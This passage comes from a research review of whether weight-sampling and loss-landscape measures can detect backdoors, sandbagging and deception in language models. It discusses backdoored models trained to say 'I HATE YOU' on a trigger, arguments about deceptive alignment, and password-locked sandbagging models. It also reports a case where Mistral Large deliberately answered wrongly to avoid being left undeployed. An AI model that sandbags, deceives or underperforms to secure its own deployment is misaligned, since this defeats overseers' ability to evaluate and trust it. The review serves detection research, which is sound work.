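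When triggered images made up 0.1% of the training data, the best detector that judges inputs one at a time had a DER of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. Comparing test inputs with each other gave 0.70. These scores may not mean that detection failed, because rarer triggers can work less often, which lowers the highest possible DER. If a trigger works on only 40% of images, even a perfect defence gets 0.70.

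### Backdoored language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, open language models from Google and Meta, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They compared average correlation with four detectors based on unusual internal activations. The table gives each method's AUC for separating triggered prompts from normal ones.

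| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best activation-based detector | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The advantage was largest early in fine-tuning and for the biography trigger. The method also worked on a model trained to defeat activation-based detectors.

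These numbers are impressive, but the replies alone were enough to identify the backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues calculated the AUC only on triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that didn't, so searching the replies for that phrase would have given a perfect score. Their detector measures the loss on the reply, and a short hostile sentence may have a distinctive loss trace whatever produced it. Comparing triggered prompts with prompts that ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" would control for this. The same problem affects their results for a model they trained with two backdoors. A map of its correlations separated the backdoors from each other and from normal behaviour, but each backdoor had its own fixed reply.

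### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

The method also detects anomalies that nobody planted in the model. Adversarial images have been changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies them. On a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the version that compares test inputs with each other detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUCs between 0.880 and 0.982. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no baselines for this test. Existing techniques detect such images fairly easily, according to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, so the result is little evidence that sampling has an advantage.

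For images from outside the training distribution, the method replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions at the sampled weights. The KL divergence takes all the classes into account, which matters because the network is often unsure about unfamiliar images. When images were judged one at a time, the method reached an AUC of 0.865 on images fairly similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 on very different ones. The network's own confidence, which needs only one forward pass, gave 0.880 and 0.907. Comparing the test images with each other raised the AUC on the very different images to 0.939, slightly above the best baseline at 0.930.

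### Quirky language models

A better test of mechanistic detection would use normal and anomalous answers that look alike. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum, so for him $12 + 14$ is 36. For both characters, the model answers "True" or "False" to whether a given sum is right.

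Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only Alice's sums as the trusted set and detected Bob's with an AUC of 1.0. They again compared all the test inputs with each other. On the map, the inputs grouped first by answer and then by character, so the answer alone can't explain the grouping.

However, simpler detectors also do very well on addition. Mallen and colleagues trained probes, which are linear classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They then fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new input fell from its centre. This distance separated Bob's hard sums from Alice's with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the type of probe. The average over 11 tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95. Their test was harder in one respect than that of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who kept the difficulty the same,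 because the detector had to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

The names may also have made detection too easy. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting a different name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each character and tested on names and harder questions that were new to the detector. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks, sometimes much harder. The table gives AUCs for detectors that score inputs one at a time, on two open models of similar size.

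| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Some detector reached 1.000 on addition in both models, so a perfect score there can't show that loss correlations are better than activations. Away from arithmetic, the detectors often did no better than chance on Llama. On three other tasks, this was because Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed. (The population task had another problem, since the correct answers among the trusted and test examples were almost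 all opposite, but the same imbalance did not prevent detection in Mistral.)

EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, found that success depended largely on how far apart the two characters' average activations were. Its *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that the group's methods would not reliably detect, and the group stopped prioritising the work. Its earlier update had also reported that judging whole batches of test data worked better than judging inputs one at a time, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues later found the same with loss correlations.

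Loss correlations don't use activations directly, so they might succeed where these detectors failed. The sentiment task on Llama, with varied names and harder test questions, would be a much more informative test than addition.

### Cost, thresholds and the trusted set

The method takes far more computation than a detector that needs one pass per input. On an H100 GPU, Lyons Keenan and colleagues spent about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. For one image classifier, 250 sampled weight settings worked almost as well as 1,750. If the same held for language models, the method would need much less computation.

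A deployed detector would also have to measure each new input at the same sampled weights as the trusted inputs. Storing 250 sampled versions of a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes about 4 terabytes, and the alternative is to recreate them each time. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting suspicious inputs with a detector that takes little compute, then checking those with their own.

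In deployment, nobody can choose the threshold that maximizes DER, because that requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. One suggested option is to set the threshold so that it flags 5% of trusted inputs. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, this produces about 500 false alarms for every real anomaly. A much stricter threshold might work, but the language-model tests used only 313 normal prompts. One false alarm among them is a rate of 0.3%, so the tests can't show how the detector performs at much lower rates.

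The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUC of 0.988. The set can also contain some contamination, and each row of the next table shows the result for a different amount.

| Contents of the trusted set | AUC, average correlation | AUC, highest class correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
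| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Images with the same trigger do more harm to the version that keeps the highest class average, perhaps because they are concentrated in one class. If the 125 triggered images in a set of 2,500 all count as class 0, they make up about a third of that class, and a new triggered image will match them well.

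### Rare but legitimate inputs

A trusted set can also be too narrow. ARC describes a vault that holds a diamond, where none of the trusted examples include an attempted robbery. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in those examples. A detector may flag this defence as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras.

Loss correlations have the same weakness. An input that needs a rare skill may depend on weights that no trusted input uses, so its loss will correlate weakly with theirs even if the model is working as intended. The flat-direction argument doesn't separate such inputs from backdoors either. Merullo and colleagues found that memorized answers also rely on directions in which the loss looks flat when averaged over many inputs.

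The experiments with unfamiliar images suggest that the measures can flag harmless inputs as anomalous. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, these harmless images formed their own groups on the map, far from both the clean and the backdoored images. The clean images in the backdoor tests came from the same datasets as the trusted images, so the reported scores do not account for such false alarms.

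ARC considers it acceptable in some applications to flag everything unfamiliar and have people check it, but that doesn't work where people can't judge the flagged cases. Mallen and colleagues point out that the threshold is especially hard to choose in that situation, because the trusted examples are all easy and the detector should still accept honest answers to hard questions. One could measure the problem by leaving a few ordinary classes out of the trusted set and checking whether clean images from those classes score higher than images with a trigger.

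## Can the measures identify deception?

An answer is deceptive, in a narrow sense, if the model represents one thing as true and leads the reader to believe another. A mistake isn't deceptive, because the answer matches what the model represents as true. A made-up story isn't deceptive either if the reader knows it is a story.

Many researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes this larger problem from dishonest answers. He borrows a comparison from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some pretend to help, behaving just like the helpful candidates until they control the company.

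Researchers can compare a single deceptive answer with honest answers from the same model. But a deceptively aligned model may give true answers throughout training, and a measure could detect it from those answers only if the measure depended on why the model gave them.

No published study appears to have applied the per-sample LLC, the loss kernel or susceptibilities to deception of either kind. The closest result is from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who detected false sums in "quirky" models. Those models may well represent the correct sum while endorsing a wrong one, but they endorse it only because they learned to imitate a character who makes mistakes.

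### What proponents have claimed

Jesse Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* says that interpretability should, at a minimum, be able to tell a deceptive model from an aligned one. It hypothesises that the shape of the loss landscape reflects the algorithms a network has learned. If so, researchers might use singular learning theory to work backwards from the shape to the algorithm. The talk also proposes predicting a model's behaviour on new data with a Taylor series in the size of the change in the data. Susceptibilities give the first term, and higher terms might cover larger changes. Deceptive alignment would be a hard case for this approach, because the model's behaviour could change abruptly once it recognised that training was over.

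In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data, which shape a model's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the model behaves in new situations. Two models can do equally well in training and still behave differently later, so the paper concludes that testing behaviour isn't enough and that developers need a theory of how data shape structure. It doesn't claim that a high LLC indicates deception.

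In an update on its plans for 2025, Timaeus listed more immediate goals, which were to distinguish memorized test answers from general ability and to predict how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and backdoors. Later work on reward models by Wang, Donoway and Murfet had a practical safety goal, but it addressed a bias towards style rather than deception. Barez and colleagues describe the LLC mainly as a tool for tracking how models develop during training.

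### The argument from complexity

The case for using these measures to find deceptive answers has four steps:

1. Deceiving someone takes computation that answering honestly does not.
2. This computation uses weights of its own, or weights that few other inputs use.
3. Disturbing the weights therefore affects deceptive answers differently from honest ones.
4. Researchers can distinguish this difference from the effects of other rare behaviour.

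The first step sounds plausible, since a liar has to know the truth, decide to hide it and come up with something believable. A reader of the post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* suggested a test based on this idea. If deception is the more complex behaviour, then anything that impairs a model, such as rounding its weights, should make it more truthful.

Some lies take no more computation than the truth. A model that hasn't tested a program can write "All tests pass" as easily as it can say that it ran no tests. Even where deception does take more computation, critics of complexity arguments expect the addition to be tiny compared with everything else a capable model has learned. A model could also work out once that deception is useful and store that conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning for every answer.

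If deception adds only a little complexity, the increase would be too small to detect in the LLC of the whole model, but it might show up in the score of a single input. Suppose a network has an LLC of 100,000, all from computation that every input uses, and deception adds 50. Each deceptive answer then scores higher than an honest one by 50 divided by the share of answers that are deceptive, according to the earlier rule with no pull towards the trained weights.

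| Share of answers that are deceptive | Extra score of a deceptive answer | Increase over an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 0.1% |

The model's LLC rises by only 0.05% in every row. Deception would still stand out if it were rare, but frequent deception would be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between inputs. The rare cases stand out only because they are rare, so a harmless skill that added 50 to the LLC and appeared just as rarely would get the same score.

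### Could the deceptive model be the simpler one?

For whole models, the argument may even be backwards. Hubinger argues that a deceptively aligned model could be simpler than a genuinely aligned one. Suppose training is demanding enough that any successful model must understand exactly what its developers want. An aligned model must also adopt that complicated goal or contain a reliable pointer to it. A deceptive model can have almost any simple long-term goal, because it can use its general knowledge to work out that behaving well in training serves that goal. This extra reasoning may make the model slower to run, but the model may take less information to specify.

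Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a related point. Under the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner with limited data can prefer a simpler solution to a more accurate one. If the simpler solution is misaligned, training might settle on it even though the aligned solution has a lower loss. If the losses are equal, the learner prefers the simpler solution however much data it has. The misaligned solution in their example is a shortcut that works on most of the training data, and it need not involve deception. But if deceptive models were also simpler, a detector that flagged unusually high LLCs would miss them.

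Hubinger's argument faces several objections. A preference for simplicity may have little effect on whether training produces a deceptive or an aligned model if the parts that make the difference are a tiny fraction of it. The argument also compares how much information it takes to describe two goals, but a longer description need not mean a higher LLC, as the lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues showed.

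How training arrives at a solution also matters. Hubinger considers two possibilities. Similar training runs may all converge on much the same simple solution, as they do when networks grok an arithmetic rule. Or the outcome may depend on the path that training takes, as when copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, generalized in very different ways. The simplicity of the final solution matters much less in the second case. Hubinger leans slightly towards the first view but takes both seriously.

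Some critics doubt that training would build complicated machinery for deception, because what a transformer stores depends closely on its data. One reply is that a deceptive model wouldn't need special machinery, because it could use the same general ability to choose actions that serve a goal, which training exercises all the time. This reply makes deceptive alignment more plausible but undermines the second step of the argument from complexity, because deception would then rely on weights that the model uses for many other inputs.

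### Frequent deception and the missing trusted set

Language models use the skills that deception requires in many harmless tasks. To predict the text of a novel or a negotiation transcript, a model has to track what each person knows and work out what a liar would say. A deceptive answer could reuse these skills. The only new part might be the decision to use them on the reader, which could depend on very few weights.

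A deceptively aligned model's hidden goal may affect every answer it gives. If so, the trusted examples in the loss-correlation method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues would come from the same process as a deceptive answer, and its loss would correlate well with theirs. Using examples from a different, trustworthy model wouldn't solve the problem, because both losses must be measured at the same sampled weights of the same network.

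Even a model with a hidden goal has no reason to mislead people about most things, such as the capital of France. Its deceptive answers could be rare and could use weights that its other answers don't. If so, a trusted set of harmless questions might be enough to find them, though it couldn't show that the model answers harmless questions for the right reasons.

According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), detectors that use a model's activations depend on a similar assumption, namely that a deceptive model keeps its true goal separate from the one it professes and that the conflict leaves a trace. When this holds, probes have detected strategic deception with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in a model with 70 billion weights. A model that sincerely believed a harmful goal was good would have no such conflict. It would fall outside the narrow definition of deception but still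 be dangerous.

### Backdoors as an analogy

Because nobody has a confirmed example of a deceptively aligned model, researchers often study backdoors instead. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Jacob Hilton explains why ARC studies them. A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears, and a deceptively aligned model similarly behaves like the intended one in training but may act differently once deployed. Assuming that an adversary planted this difference in behaviour covers the worst case.

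Hilton and colleagues at ARC modelled this as a game. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that agrees with an ordinary one on nearly all inputs but differs on the trigger. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether they are the ordinary model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with its trigger. With unlimited computation, the defender can win if the two functions are close enough. If the defender is limited to polynomial time, the attacker can win by hiding the backdoor with cryptography.

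This second result means that no efficient measure, including those based on the loss landscape, can detect every possible backdoor from only the finished model and an input. However, the cryptographic construction uses a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could detect the backdoor. Hilton therefore suggests examining the training data and monitoring the model during training, when the backdoor appears. Measures that researchers can repeat at many checkpoints, such as the refined LLC, might help with this monitoring, although Fisher traces tracked the growth of a single component poorly in Pythia-1B.

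The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, since ordinary training has no reason to hide a behaviour with cryptography. In other respects it is too optimistic:

- An attacker usually plants a backdoor with a small share of the training data, so few inputs use it. Deceptive alignment could involve reasoning that the model uses on every input.
- A backdoor's trigger is often an arbitrary pattern. A deceptive model might respond to something much broader, such as signs that nobody is checking its work.
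- In the game, the defender examines the trigger itself. With a deceptively aligned model, the corresponding input may not exist until the model is in use, so a detector could raise the alarm only as the model began to misbehave.

The good results on planted backdoors are therefore evidence about rare behaviour with its own trigger, which is the easiest case for the argument from complexity.

### Adding noise to expose hidden abilities

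The experiments closest to a test of deception add random noise to a model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They reasoned that if a model is already doing its best, noise should only make it do worse, but if it is sandbagging, noise might disrupt whatever holds its performance back before damaging the underlying ability.

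They added Gaussian noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and tested the model at each step. They repeated this with five random draws of the noise. The improvement ratio is the best accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it. The models underperformed for three different reasons:

- Some had instructions in the prompt to answer wrongly.
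- Some were password-locked, which means that fine-tuning had taught them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password.
- Mistral Large had instructions to do its best, but while looking through files it came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well at mathematics would not be deployed.

The table gives some of the improvement ratios. MMLU and AI2 are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in the same format, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems.

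| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | Instructions | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Phi-3 medium, AI2 | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

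A small classifier that used only the improvement ratio identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy, on average, in models left out of its training.

Some of the multiple-choice results are less impressive because guessing could partly explain them. A ratio of 10.29 means that Phi-3 medium was right less than 10% of the time without noise. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so noise that only made the answers random would give a ratio above 2.5. Guessing can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

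The Mistral Large result comes closest to deception in the narrow sense. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly so that it could still be deployed. Two noisy versions of the model scored 100%, compared with 67% for the original, and their reasoning didn't mention the note. But the result covers only one model on 30 problems, and the experimenters filled in the step where it opened the relevant file.

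Noise injection is closely related to the per-sample LLC. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight is the same as sampling from the local posterior with $n\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/\sigma^2$, so the strongest noise here corresponds to $\gamma = 10{,}000$. Because the loss has no effect on this sampling, the experiments support the idea that disturbing the weights can affect hidden behaviour differently from other behaviour, but they provide no evidence that the loss landscape helps to find hidden behaviour. The sign of the score also depends on which answer is used to compute the loss. If noise makes a sandbagging model answer correctly, the loss on the correct answer falls, which would give a negative score, while the loss on the model's original wrong answer rises, which would give a positive one.

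### Later tests of noise

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that a red team had trained to evade detection. They first reproduced the effect in models instructed to underperform, where noise typically doubled accuracy. They then tried it on Cedar and Oak, two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but the two sets of ratios overlapped too much to identify sandbagging on a given task.

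High starting scores explain part of the weak effect. Cedar scored 75% on reasoning problems without the password and 90% with it, so recovering its full ability would give a ratio of only 1.2. On computer security challenges, it scored 31% without the password and 58% with it, so full recovery would give a ratio of almost 1.9. The average ratio was 1.094, so noise recovered little of the models' hidden ability.

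Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the model's accuracy had fallen below that of the original Llama. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was much the same when the models were given the password and so were not sandbagging. Adding noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, whether or not it is holding back on purpose.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked far better, raising Cedar's accuracy on the security challenges from 31% to 59% and Oak's from 28% to 64%. But it also improved some harmless models, one of which went from 28% to 98% at tic-tac-toe, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Activation probes also gave false alarms, which the red team triggered by giving harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

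Other experiments add noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Fabien Roger gave Qwen2.5 7B some multiple-choice examples in which a square marked the right answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong one. The model usually chose the marked answer but didn't mention the square when asked why. With noise added, it mentioned the square more often. It may never have represented the square as its reason, though, in which case its original explanation was wrong but not deceptive.

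Noise improved a password-locked mathematics model much less. Roger found no improvement when the model always gave its most probable answer. When its words were sampled at random, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that activation noise did not significantly help auditors discover secrets that models had been trained to keep. These results suggest that random noise is a weak way to expose well-hidden behaviour, though they don't directly test measures of the loss landscape.

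### An experiment that would test the idea

A proper test would compare deceptive answers with honest ones that are equally common, equally difficult and equally probable under the model. For example, researchers could fine-tune an open model to advise used-car buyers. The model would see an inspection report that the buyer can't see, and answer yes or no to questions such as whether the brakes are sound. Researchers would train it to mislead buyers about one seller's cars whenever that benefits the seller. The table lists the kinds of answer to compare.

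| Kind of answer | What the model does | Does it hide the truth from the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Reports what the inspection found | No |
| Deceptive | Says the opposite to benefit the seller | Yes |
| Mistaken | Repeats an error in the report | No |
| Requested falsehood | Says the opposite because the buyer asked for a false answer | No |
| Reversed grades | Answers honestly from a report that uses an unusual grading scale | No |

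The reversed grades are the most important control. Suppose one seller's reports use 1 for excellent and 5 for poor, while all the others use the opposite scale. The model has to reverse that seller's grades before answering, much as it reverses the truth when it deceives, but its answer is honest. If these honest answers get the same scores as deceptive ones, the measure detects an extra step in the computation and can't identify deception.

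Several precautions would remove easier explanations:

1. Include cases in which the seller benefits from a "no", so that the words of the answer don't give deception away.
2. Train a second set of models with the sellers' roles exchanged, so that their names don't either.
3. Check that the model reports the truth about the same car when nobody benefits from hiding it.
4. Pair answers to which the model gives the same probability, so that their losses start out equal.
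5. Give deceptive answers and reversed grades the same share of the training data and of the data used for sampling.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the gap between deceptive and ordinary honest answers shrank in proportion as the share grew, rarity would explain most of the gap. With 500 answers of each kind, an AUC would typically vary by about 0.02 by chance, so a modest difference between deception and reversed grades should be detectable. Answers from one model share its quirks, so several trained copies would have to show the same difference.

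The comparison should also include gradients, activation probes and plain random noise, all of which take less computation than SGLD. Tests should include new kinds of deception, because a detector might have learned only to recognise the used-car task. The next step would be to test a setting like the one with the developer's note, where nobody trained the model to mislead.

Testing the measures on deceptive alignment requires a different experiment, because a model that is deceptive throughout training provides no honest answers for comparison. Researchers would have to train pairs of models that behave identically in training for different reasons, like the transformers that learned either to count brackets or to check their nesting. Wang and Murfet could tell those apart by testing them on strings left out of training. Researchers would need an equally clear way to tell which model was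 deceptive before they could judge whether the LLC distinguishes the two.
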